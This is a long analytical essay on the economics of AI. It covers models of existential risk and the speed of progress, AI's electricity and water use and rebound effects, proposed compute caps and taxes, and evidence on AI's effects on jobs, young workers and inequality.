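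Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)* (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), reach a similar conclusion about AI that can do all economically valuable work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to push companies into handing their main decisions to such AI. Output could then grow by 20–30% a year, roughly as fast as computing hardware has improved. People would become enormously rich if the AI shared human goals, but might die out, at once or later, if it didn't. With realistic values for people's dislike of risk, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer never to develop the AI if nothing could reduce the danger to zero. The planner would accept the remaining risk only if wellbeing could rise without limit, and even then would pay heavily for safety.

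Medicine is the main exception. Extra years of healthy life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduced deaths from disease and ageing, a planner could accept a large existential risk even when γ is 2 or more. The hope of curing diseases is therefore a much stronger argument for developing AI quickly than the hope of raising GDP.

These calculations also suggest how much a country should spend on making AI safe. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, discusses Jones's later estimates in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's main version, which also gives them no weight, the worthwhile amount is above 8%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths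 from COVID.

### When faster progress raises the risk

Real governments don't behave like the planner in these models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar of every 850,000 in world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and spending that also serves other purposes. But even a thousand times as much would have been only about 0.1% of world output.

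In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress still helps even if the planner cares very little about future generations and so spends too little on safety. The result reverses if safety measures improve at their own pace, regardless of new technology. In their example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a policy factor. Policy improves steadily with time, so the factor falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², while technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is less than 1, cumulative risk is 1 ÷ (1 − k), so faster technological growth raises it.

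If technology stands still, k is 0, cumulative risk is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving forever. If k is 0.5, the chance falls to 14%. If k is 1 or more, technology advances too fast for policy to keep up, and a catastrophe is certain. Stagnation was fatal in the simplest model, but here it is the safest choice because policy keeps improving while technology stands still.

The result can also reverse if the danger comes from developing technology quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk", as opposed to the "state risk" of living with technologies that already exist. Suppose the annual hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed has these effects:

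| ζ | Hazard per year | Total risk from a given advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | Halves |
| 1 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

If each experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, ζ is 1, and doing the experiments faster makes any disaster happen sooner but no more likely. But ζ could be above 1 if people who hurry make more mistakes, or have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

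Existing technologies and new experiments both carry risk, and the safest speed of growth depends on which risk is larger. Suppose ζ is 2, and that at today's speed existing technologies bring a risk of 0.1% a year and new experiments bring 0.4%. An advance that takes ten years would then add 1% and 4%, for a total of 5%. At half the speed, it would take twenty years and add 2% from each, for a total of 4%. At a quarter of the speed, it would take forty years, and the total would return to 5% because people would be exposed to the risk from existing technologies for longer. Half speed is therefore the safest. If the two yearly risks were swapped, so that existing technologies were more dangerous, the safest speed would be double today's.

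In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on that version, concludes that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. This overstates the finding, because a positive rate of progress can still be much slower than today's, as in the example above.

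Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can reduce risk even when ζ is well above 1, provided that policy already sacrifices something for safety, because a burst of experiments prompts society to sacrifice more. In their simulation, these sacrifices begin about 25 years from now. The result also assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment at once, which is true of testing sewage for new viruses but not of safety equipment in laboratories. Some AI safety research protects many systems, but developers still have to test each new model.

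### Is AI an exception?

O'Neill and colleagues in effect claim that AI meets both of these conditions. They cite Veblen on the slowness of institutions to argue that policy fails to keep up. They also suggest that AI could make policy worse, because misinformation can weaken the institutions that oversee safety. On speed, they argue that competition pushes companies to hurry and that AI may accelerate its own development. If they are right about both conditions, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic result need not apply to AI. But they don't support these claims with a formal model or estimate how strong either effect is.

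To find out whether speed itself is dangerous, researchers could count serious AI incidents for each step in capability. Counting them per month would be misleading, because if ζ is 1, a company that doubles its speed will have twice as many incidents a month but the same number per step. More incidents per step at higher speeds would suggest that ζ is above 1, but could also mean that more capable models are more dangerous at any speed. The best comparison would therefore be between companies that developed similar models at different speeds. Even then, researchers would have to assume that the rate of these smaller incidents is related to the chance of a catastrophe.

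To test whether policy is keeping up, researchers could measure how long it takes to develop a reliable safeguard after each dangerous capability appears. Suppose the delay is twelve months. If AI development doubles in speed and the delay stays the same, AI will advance twice as far before each safeguard is ready, exposing people to more powerful systems without protection. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the delay will fall to six months and the gap in capability will stay the same.

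So far, the evidence on policy is stronger than the evidence on speed. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model tightens safety rules when faster growth is coming, because there is more to protect. Anthropic did the opposite when it loosened its promise to pause, and governments have not imposed the common rules that company leaders asked for. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh attributes this to incentives. Safety benefits everyone, so each company and country has a reason to let others provide it, while the profits and strategic advantages of more powerful AI go mainly to whoever builds it. This policy failure is serious, but it reverses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result only if it also lasts. For AI, a few years of weak rules might be long enough if AGI arrives during them.

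### Slowing the economy or slowing AI

Supporters of a steady-state economy sometimes blame growth more directly. Rollo argues that the pursuit of growth since the mid-20th century has accompanied unrestrained technology and encouraged recklessness in Silicon Valley. He calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". AGI is attractive in an economy whose goal is constant growth because it would greatly increase productivity. He also warns that AI could treat people as people have treated other animals. Humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals, and an AI that needed ever more energy and materials could displace humans as humans have displaced wild mammals.

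The comparison with other animals illustrates well what unlimited expansion can do, but it doesn't show that slower economic growth would slow AI. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing almost fivefold a year, while the world economy grows by a few per cent. If rich economies stopped growing for five years instead of growing by 2% a year, they would end up about 9% smaller than otherwise. If the computing power used for training were also 9% lower than otherwise, AI developers would be only about three weeks behind schedule.

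The true effect could be larger, because investors fund AI in the hope of future profits, and a long stagnation might deter them. But stagnation could also have the opposite effect, because a government that had not chosen it might see AI as the best chance of reviving growth.

Slower growth would help more if safety research needs time more than it needs money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher behind the study's extinction scenario, has argued that the work of building powerful AI is easier to divide among many people and computers than the work of making it safe. If he is right, growth speeds up the building of powerful AI more than it speeds up safety research. But slowing the whole economy is a clumsy way to gain time, because it would also delay vaccines, cleaner energy and help for the poor.

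Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only when every technology speeds up or slows down together. They acknowledge that governments can often treat technologies separately, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses, and that this may reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of development. They also say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, so someone could accept the whole paper and still want to slow AI.

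Even supporters of a steady-state economy choose measures that target AI specifically when they want to slow it. In June 2026, Bloomington, Indiana, where Rollo sits on the city council, passed a resolution calling for a moratorium on AGI. The "compute budgets" that O'Neill and colleagues propose would also restrict AI directly. A country could adopt either policy while its economy kept growing. Dropping GDP as a goal might still make governments more willing to pass such measures.

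Ord's estimates of existential risk suggest that delaying AI could be worthwhile even if the delay made AI only slightly safer. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, he puts the risk over the next century at about 17%, of which about 10 percentage points come from AI. The other 7 points amount to roughly 0.07 points a year. If a year's delay reduced the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%, that 0.1-point reduction would outweigh the extra year of other risks. This rough calculation leaves out any help AI might give against those other risks, and assumes that the delay comes before anyone has built dangerous AI.

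After that point, delay is riskier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and research on safety. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Slowing down alone adds months of danger without removing any steps. Delay helps only if the company uses the time for safety research and the research works, and nobody has measured how well it works.

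Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases his example on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed for 18 months. A regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1% a month, without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Staying under that limit requires safety research that makes the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, the research takes about 17 months in total.

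Gan finds that the company can meet both requirements by doing safety research first and then developing its models at the original pace. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the total risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The plan works partly because the company's computing power quadruples every year. After waiting a year, it needs only an eighth of its computing power for development that would previously have taken half, and can use the rest to keep improving safety. An economic slowdown that also stopped computing power from growing would remove this advantage.

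## Would more efficient AI use fewer resources?

AI computing uses electricity, water and minerals. Engineers keep reducing the amount each task needs, but O'Neill and colleagues doubt that this will protect the environment. When a factory becomes more efficient, they write, "we don't just bank the savings. We produce and consume substantially more". They expect the same of AI, and they fear that growth driven by AI would outweigh any resources it saved elsewhere.

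### How efficiency can increase use

Economists express the rebound effect as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a company's AI uses 100 units of electricity a year, and engineers cut the energy per query by 90%. If people send the same number of queries, the company saves 90 units. If they send five times as many because queries have become cheaper, the company uses 50 units and saves 50, so the rebound is 1 − (50 ÷ 90), or 44%. If they send twenty times as many, total use doubles to 200 units, so the saving is −100 and the rebound is 211%.

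A rebound above 100% means that efficiency has increased total use. Economists call this backfire, or Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Some economists deny that it happens, but *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes that theoretical work has made it at least a reasonable hypothesis. Backfire requires demand to respond strongly to price. In the example, total use increases only if the number of queries rises more than tenfold. Companies also have to pay for chips and staff, so a 90% cut in energy alone would lower the cost of a query by much less than 90%.

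The formula counts only the extra use that efficiency causes. Suppose queries would have risen fivefold anyway, because AI had become more useful. Without the improvement, the company would have used 500 units. It actually uses 200, so it saves 300 of a possible 450, and the rebound is 33%. Total use still doubles, but here efficiency has prevented a larger increase.

This makes rebound hard to prove from totals. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025), the best-known paper on the subject, treats AI as a clear case. It cites NVIDIA's shipment of 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even as AI chips and data centres became more efficient. Rebound could explain the increase, but so could AI suddenly becoming popular for other reasons.

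### How much electricity and water AI uses

According to the latest figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 485 billion kilowatt-hours (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, April 2026). That was 17% more than in 2024, and use by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%. All data centres together accounted for about 1.7% of the world's electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

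The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency was still warning in November of a possible doubling.

The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity in 2025 and each task needed a tenth as much, they could have done about 15 times as many tasks. The IEA says the number of active users roughly tripled, so the number of tasks per user could have risen about fivefold. Much of this extra capacity probably went into harder tasks. Generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. If AI answered every ordinary internet search in the world with simple text, doing so would use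 less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

The growth curves in O'Neill and colleagues' supplement suggest a similar increase. The computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improved about 1.4-fold. If the efficiency of all the installed chips had improved at that rate, their electricity use would have risen by about 60% a year.

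Energy use per query can fall while total use rises, as it has at Google. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the energy for a median text prompt to Gemini, its AI model, fell 33-fold in one year. Yet Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Those data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and its cloud business, so more efficient prompts caused at most part of the increase. The median also doesn't reflect the most demanding uses, so the typical prompt can use less energy while a small number of very long tasks use more and more.

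Figures on water are older and easier to misread. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres a year, including water used to produce their electricity. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, cite a projection that AI alone would withdraw between 4,200 and 6,600 billion litres in 2027. Withdrawal includes water that a power station takes from a river and returns, whereas consumption includes only water that evaporates or is otherwise lost. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2% of the world's withdrawals. The main danger is local, because companies often build data centres in places already short of water.

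### Will demand level off?

Between 2010 and 2018, data centres became so much more efficient that they did 6.5 times as much computation with only about 6% more electricity. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) attributes this small increase to natural limits on demand for earlier services. People can watch only so much video in a day, however cheap it becomes.

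Wiesner and his co-authors think that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, have no such limit. More computation usually gives a better answer, so a developer can immediately use any gain in efficiency for longer reasoning. The researchers also expect hardware gains to become harder to find. The most efficient large data centres already use only about 10% more electricity than the computers inside them need, which leaves little to save on cooling.

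Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models needed far less computing power than comparable ones. An answer of 80 tokens from a reasoning model may require about 800 tokens of hidden reasoning. If the energy per token falls by 90% but the model produces ten times as many tokens, the saving disappears. They also cite a 2,800% surge in DeepSeek's popularity, but some of those users probably switched from other companies' models, so not all of their use added to the total.

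The argument about reasoning models is plausible, but Wiesner and colleagues overstate it when they describe "virtually unbounded demand". Customers have to pay for the computation, and if each doubling improves an answer by only a little, they will eventually decide that the next one isn't worth the price. Efficiency delays that point but doesn't remove it. The tenfold yearly fall in energy per task also suggests that engineers haven't run out of improvements.

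Forecasts of data centres' electricity use deserve caution, because several have been much too high. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that similar warnings during the dot-com boom proved false. They also cite an IEA forecast that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2026, from about 2% of the world total. The IEA's newer figure for 2025 is lower than that starting point, partly because the earlier one included cryptocurrency. But electricity use is clearly no longer flat. It rose from about 205 TWh in 2018 to 485 TWh in 2025, although the two estimates come from different researchers.

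### Effects beyond the data centre

So far the extra use has been of AI itself, which economists call direct rebound. AI can also increase consumption of other things. People may spend the money or time it saves them on something that pollutes, and AI-targeted advertising may persuade them to buy more. Such effects are hard to add up. Google's data suggest that the routes its AI navigation recommends reduce emissions by an average of 3.4%, but easier journeys might also encourage people to drive more.

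The widest effect is through economic growth. The IEA estimates that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. Known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% if companies adopted them widely. Depending on how fast AI spreads, growth could cancel these savings or leave a modest benefit. The effect of growth is fairly small because the IEA expects most of the growth to be in services in rich countries, where extra output takes less energy. It finds that energy policy and energy technology matter much more. But the IEA assumes a moderate boost to productivity, so its estimate doesn't rule out the environmental damage that O'Neill and his co-authors fear from explosive growth.

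Most research on AI and the environment ignores these wider effects. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 523 environmental studies and found that 82% portrayed AI's impact as positive and 8% as negative. These shares depended on what each study examined.

| What the study examined | Share of studies | Share that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Particular applications, such as smart electricity grids | 58% | 92% |
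| Computing itself, including chips and data centres | 31% | 69% |
| Wider effects, such as rebound and changes in behaviour | 11% | 53% |

Many of the applications were designed to help the environment, and studies of them were favourable, as might be expected. But the mix of studies explains only part of the optimism. If each of the three groups counted equally, about 71% would still be positive. These percentages also measure researchers' opinions rather than tonnes of carbon, so a study of a coal-fired grid counts the same as a study of a greenhouse, even though the grid could affect emissions far more.

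Only about 18 of the 523 studies in the review dealt with rebound, and most research on wider effects was conceptual rather than based on measurement. None of the studies explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens polluting industries, though there is reason to suspect that it does. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) notes that AI can lower the cost of extracting oil and gas, which could increase demand for them. According to Luccioni and colleagues, one deal between Microsoft and ExxonMobil aimed to expand production by 50,000 barrels a day, and Microsoft left the resulting emissions out of its own accounts.

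O'Neill co-wrote both this review and the paper on reasoning models, so neither provides independent support for his argument about the economy.

### Can GDP grow while environmental damage falls?

A growing economy can do less environmental damage if the damage per dollar of output falls fast enough. Economists call this absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, the damage still rises, but more slowly than GDP.

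O'Neill and colleagues rely on a 2020 review by the ecologist Helmut Haberl and his co-authors, which covered 835 articles. Haberl's team found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but long-lasting absolute decoupling was rare. They concluded that decoupling was happening too slowly, and Kallis and colleagues later reached the same conclusion.

More optimistic claims have appeared since. A British think tank, the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, said in December 2025 that countries producing 92% of world output had decoupled growth from emissions, including emissions from imports. The degrowth economist Timothée Parrique, who disputes such claims, objects in *A response to Jonathan Aldred* that this one does not show whether emissions are falling fast enough to meet climate targets.

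He also examines two celebrated cases of decoupling, Romania and Ireland. Romania's emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023, but much of the fall came when its communist economy collapsed. Emissions per person, counting imports, rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023, and the country's material use rose by 88% between 1992 and 2021. In Ireland, one analysis found that emissions per person halved between 2005 and 2020, while another found that total emissions in 2023 were about the same as in 1995. Part of the difference comes from the starting year, since Irish emissions rose until the 2008 financial crisis and then fell. Multinational companies' profits also inflate Ireland's GDP, which makes its decoupling look more impressive.

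Parrique illustrates the speed required with an imaginary country that must cut its emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 20 million in ten years, or by about 15% a year. Its economy grows by 1% a year, and its emissions per unit of output have been falling by 2.2% a year. To meet the target while still growing, it would have to cut emissions per unit of output about seven times faster. If it kept cutting them at the old rate, GDP would have to shrink by about 13% a year.

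After ten years of that, GDP would be 75% lower, a far worse collapse than the Great Depression. Parrique considers both extremes unlikely. By his numbers, ordinary growth adds little to the problem over a decade. Emissions per unit of output must fall by 82% with 1% annual growth and by 80% with no growth, so almost all of the reduction has to come from cleaner technology or from changes in what people consume. Growth would matter much more if AI made it explosive. At 18% a year, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 96%.

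The economist Jonathan Aldred makes a related point in *Degrowth as climate policy*, the January 2026 paper that Parrique is answering. Aldred wants policies that reduce harmful consumption directly, whatever happens to GDP. He warns that degrowth could slow decoupling, because a shrinking economy might invest less in clean technology. Parrique replies that growth funds motorways as well as railways, and that closing polluting industries frees workers and materials for cleaner ones. That is possible, but only if something moves them there, and in an unplanned recession the workers may be left unemployed.

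Parrique's stronger objection is that carbon is a poor guide to other kinds of damage. A country can replace coal with wind and solar power, but it still needs materials and land to build houses. Similarly, Google reported that its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12% in 2024, even though they used more electricity, because it had bought more clean power. But buying clean power doesn't reduce the amount of metal in its chips or water in its cooling systems.

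### Caps and taxes

O'Neill and colleagues propose a cap on the energy or computation that data centres may use. They also propose a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which would charge users for the environmental harm they cause.

Suppose a country's data centres use 100 TWh of electricity a year, each megawatt-hour does $40 of environmental harm, and each $10 added to the price of a megawatt-hour reduces use by 5 TWh. A tax of $40 per megawatt-hour would reduce use to 80 TWh. A cap of 80 TWh with tradable permits would do the same, and the permits would cost $40 per megawatt-hour. Now suppose a new kind of AI makes companies want 50% more electricity at any given price.

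| Policy | Use before | Extra cost before | Use after | Extra cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 TWh | $0 | 150 TWh | $0 |
| Tax | 80 TWh | $40 | 120 TWh | $40 |
| Cap | 80 TWh | $40 | 80 TWh | $93 |

The tax fixes the cost of each unit but leaves total use uncertain, while the cap fixes total use but leaves the cost uncertain. A tax is better when each extra unit does about the same harm, as one industry's carbon emissions do, because companies will use more only when the benefit exceeds the damage. A cap is better when the harm rises sharply past a certain point, such as when a town runs out of water.

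O'Neill and colleagues say that caps "guarantee sustainability", but this is true only if governments set them low enough and nobody can avoid them. Caps also require a way to divide the limited computing. If companies trade permits, an advertiser might outbid a cancer researcher. Wiesner and colleagues suggest restricting the most demanding AI to uses that improve wellbeing, and give holiday planning as an example of a use with limited social value. Somebody would then have to judge thousands of uses, and many people would disagree with the results.

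The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. If hardware keeps improving at the rate in O'Neill and colleagues' data, a fixed energy cap would allow about six times as much computation after five years. Such a cap would protect the electricity grid but do little to slow the development of dangerous AI. A cap on computation would restrict AI more directly, but it would be an imprecise way to limit environmental damage, because the same computation does far more damage on a coal-fired grid than on a clean one.

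A tax on tokens has the same weakness. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) considers the objection that such a tax would suppress the extra demand that cheaper AI creates. It replies that governments could wait to collect the tax until AI had begun to transform the economy. Waiting might suit a tax meant to share AI's profits, but by then companies would have built many of the data centres that an environmental tax should discourage.

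The European Union aims for GDP growth and already caps emissions from power stations through a system of tradable permits. When a new data centre there draws power from a gas-fired plant, it mostly raises the price of permits rather than total emissions under the cap.

### If the computing moves elsewhere

By 2026, several governments had restricted data centres, mostly by limiting new buildings or grid connections rather than the total energy or computation companies could use. Amsterdam paused new data centres in 2019, and in 2022 the Dutch government halted permits for the largest ones, then confined them to a few areas. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, but data centres' share of Irish electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. A ban on new connections works slowly because data centres often reserve a larger connection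 than they need at first and add servers over several years. In December 2025, Ireland's regulator decided to allow new connections under strict conditions, including that large data centres provide their own generation or storage.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built rapidly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, but Johor was also an obvious alternative for companies that wanted to serve Singapore.

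Moving AI work to another country can raise or lower its emissions. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, took 21.5 million kilowatt-hours and emitted about 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the American grid. The same training would have emitted about 750 tonnes in Sweden and 14,737 in India. If Sweden introduced a strict cap and the work moved to India, emissions from that work would rise almost twentyfold. The cap could still look like a success in Sweden, because the country would have more electricity for its homes and factories.

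Companies can also get around a limit without leaving the country. In the United States, where connecting to the grid is slow, developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15–27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A rule that covered only grid connections would encourage more companies to generate their own power, whereas a tax on emissions would apply to electricity from either source.

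A government could discourage relocation by charging for the emissions behind imported computing, much as the European Union has begun to do for imported steel and cement. It would need to know where a company ran each model and how much energy the model used. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite an analysis in which 84% of the use of leading language models was of models whose developers disclosed nothing about the models' environmental impact.

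## Does AI threaten the jobs people value most?

Earlier machines mostly replaced physical labour. AI can also write, reason and make decisions, so O'Neill and colleagues fear that it will take over work that gives people's lives meaning. To test part of this idea, they compared people's satisfaction in different occupations with those occupations' exposure to automation.

### Job satisfaction and exposure to automation

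O'Neill and his co-authors took their data on job satisfaction from a survey by Payscale, an American company that collects information on wages. The survey collected answers from 2.7 million people between June 2013 and June 2015. For each occupation, the researchers averaged the share of workers who were fairly or extremely satisfied with their job and the share who thought their work made the world a better place. An occupation in which 60% of workers were satisfied and 80% thought their work improved the world would score 0.7.

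The researchers compared these scores with two estimates of exposure to automation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the older one in 2013. The newer one comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper mainly by researchers at OpenAI. The satisfaction survey and both estimates covered 417 occupations. For each estimate, O'Neill and colleagues fitted a straight line:

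score = a + b × exposure

| Exposure estimate | a | b (standard error) | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 0.699 | −0.166 (0.013) | 0.269 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | 0.597 | 0.046 (0.020) | 0.010 |

Exposure runs from 0 to 1, so b is the difference in score between an occupation with no exposure and one with full exposure. With the 2013 estimates, the score falls by 16.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 53%. With the 2023 estimates, it rises by 4.6 points, from about 60% to 64%. Adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in scores that exposure accounts for, is 27% with the older estimates and 1% with the newer ones.

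O'Neill and colleagues are right that the newer estimates no longer show automation mainly threatening the least satisfying jobs. But the new pattern is too weak to show that AI threatens satisfying jobs more than others. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.6-point rise runs from about 0.7 to 8.5 points, and an occupation's exposure barely helps predict its satisfaction score.

The results also don't show that satisfying jobs became easier to automate between 2013 and 2023. Both regressions use the same satisfaction scores, so the change comes entirely from the exposure estimates, which measure different things. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers, including those that control robots, could take over an entire occupation. Eloundou and her co-authors estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help with. Washing dishes seems fairly easy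 to automate if robots count, but a language model can't help much with it. If robots improve, the old pattern could return.

Exposure to a language model is different from replacement. A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without making the result worse. By this measure, Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. O'Neill and colleagues list teachers and therapists among the people whose work AI now threatens to automate. But a therapist who used AI to write up notes in half the time would have more time for patients.

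People can also love a job and dislike many of its tasks. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to do the repetitive and dangerous work that people dislike and leave them teaching, caring, art and research. Comparing whole occupations can't show whether AI is taking over the tasks people dislike or the ones they value. Researchers would need to ask people how they feel about each task, then ask again after their employer had introduced AI. The existing satisfaction data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI makes a job better or worse for the people who keep it.

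Companies may automate the wrong tasks because replacing an hour of work saves them more when the worker earns $60 than when the worker earns $15, however much either enjoys it. Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid jobs may be more exposed to language models, so the largest savings could well come from work that people would rather keep. This supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that the profit motive can direct AI away from what people want. A profitable company would have the same incentive in an economy that wasn't growing.

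### Will AI replace workers or assist them?

Many economists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did. Many AI researchers think AGI would cause mass unemployment. The two groups disagree mainly about whether people will still be needed once AI can do most of a job.

Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day, and AI lets each translate 20. If customers still want 1,000 pages a day, only 50 translators will have work. If translation becomes so cheap that customers want 2,500 pages, there will be work for 125. This is the rebound effect again. The extra demand that could cancel AI's environmental savings could also protect jobs, but only if the work still requires a translator. If AI can do the whole job, companies can meet the extra demand without hiring anyone.

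The best recent evidence on employment, from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), shows no sign of mass unemployment. The study used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers, on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these employers rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

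Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

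Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them or cutting basic pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained from experience. Using data on how people use Claude, they also found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work.

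Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large employers and exposed occupations.

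Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since they made companies more cautious about hiring. But in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that interest rates don't adequately explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computing jobs. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford University, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

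If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, an occupation can look healthy while becoming very hard to enter. People who already do valued work keep it, but newcomers find fewer openings. An employer that stops hiring beginners may also run short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can do their work by then too.

### Who would receive the gains?

O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. He expects employers to use AI to replace workers, which "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blames capitalism for this, not AI.

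Suppose a company sells $10 million of services a year, pays $6 million in wages and $3 million in other costs, and keeps $1 million in profit. If it replaces half its staff with AI that costs $1 million, the workers lose $3 million in wages, the AI developer gains $1 million and the company's owners gain $2 million.

The owners may not keep their gain for long. If rivals can buy the same AI, they may cut prices until profits fall back to $1 million, and customers would save the other $2 million. Competition makes the race to build AI more dangerous, but here it would spread the benefits more widely. But if only one or two companies sold the AI, they could raise its price from $1 million to nearly $3 million and take most of the savings for themselves.

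Wealthy people own most shares in these companies, so a shift from wages to profits increases inequality. If everyone owned an equal share, higher profits would make up for lost wages on average. Hinton's warning is therefore about who owns the machines, and the same problem could arise whether or not a government tried to raise GDP.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a basic income, partly because companies can't sell the goods that AI makes if most people have no money. They add that redistributing income is not enough, because it leaves wealth, and the power that comes with it, with the same people. Hinton's forecast of massive unemployment has not come true so far, but a government that waited for mass unemployment would have to design these policies during a crisis.

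### Inequality between countries

O'Neill and colleagues apply the same argument to the world economy. Poorer countries supply minerals for AI hardware, and people there do much of the insecure, low-paid work of labelling data and checking AI's answers. Making chips and running data centres uses water and electricity and produces electronic waste. A few companies in rich countries receive most of the profits. Systems trained mainly on Western data may also neglect other languages and cultures. O'Neill and colleagues cite one forecast in which AI has little effect on world output or employment but increases inequality between countries.

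"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" doesn't estimate how much each country gains or loses, so it is hard to tell whether AI is any worse in this respect than phones or laptops. A data-labelling job can be badly paid by European standards and still be better than the local alternatives. For many poorer countries, losing such work could do more harm than having it. The Philippines and India earn a lot of money by answering calls and doing office work for foreign companies, work that AI can increasingly do.

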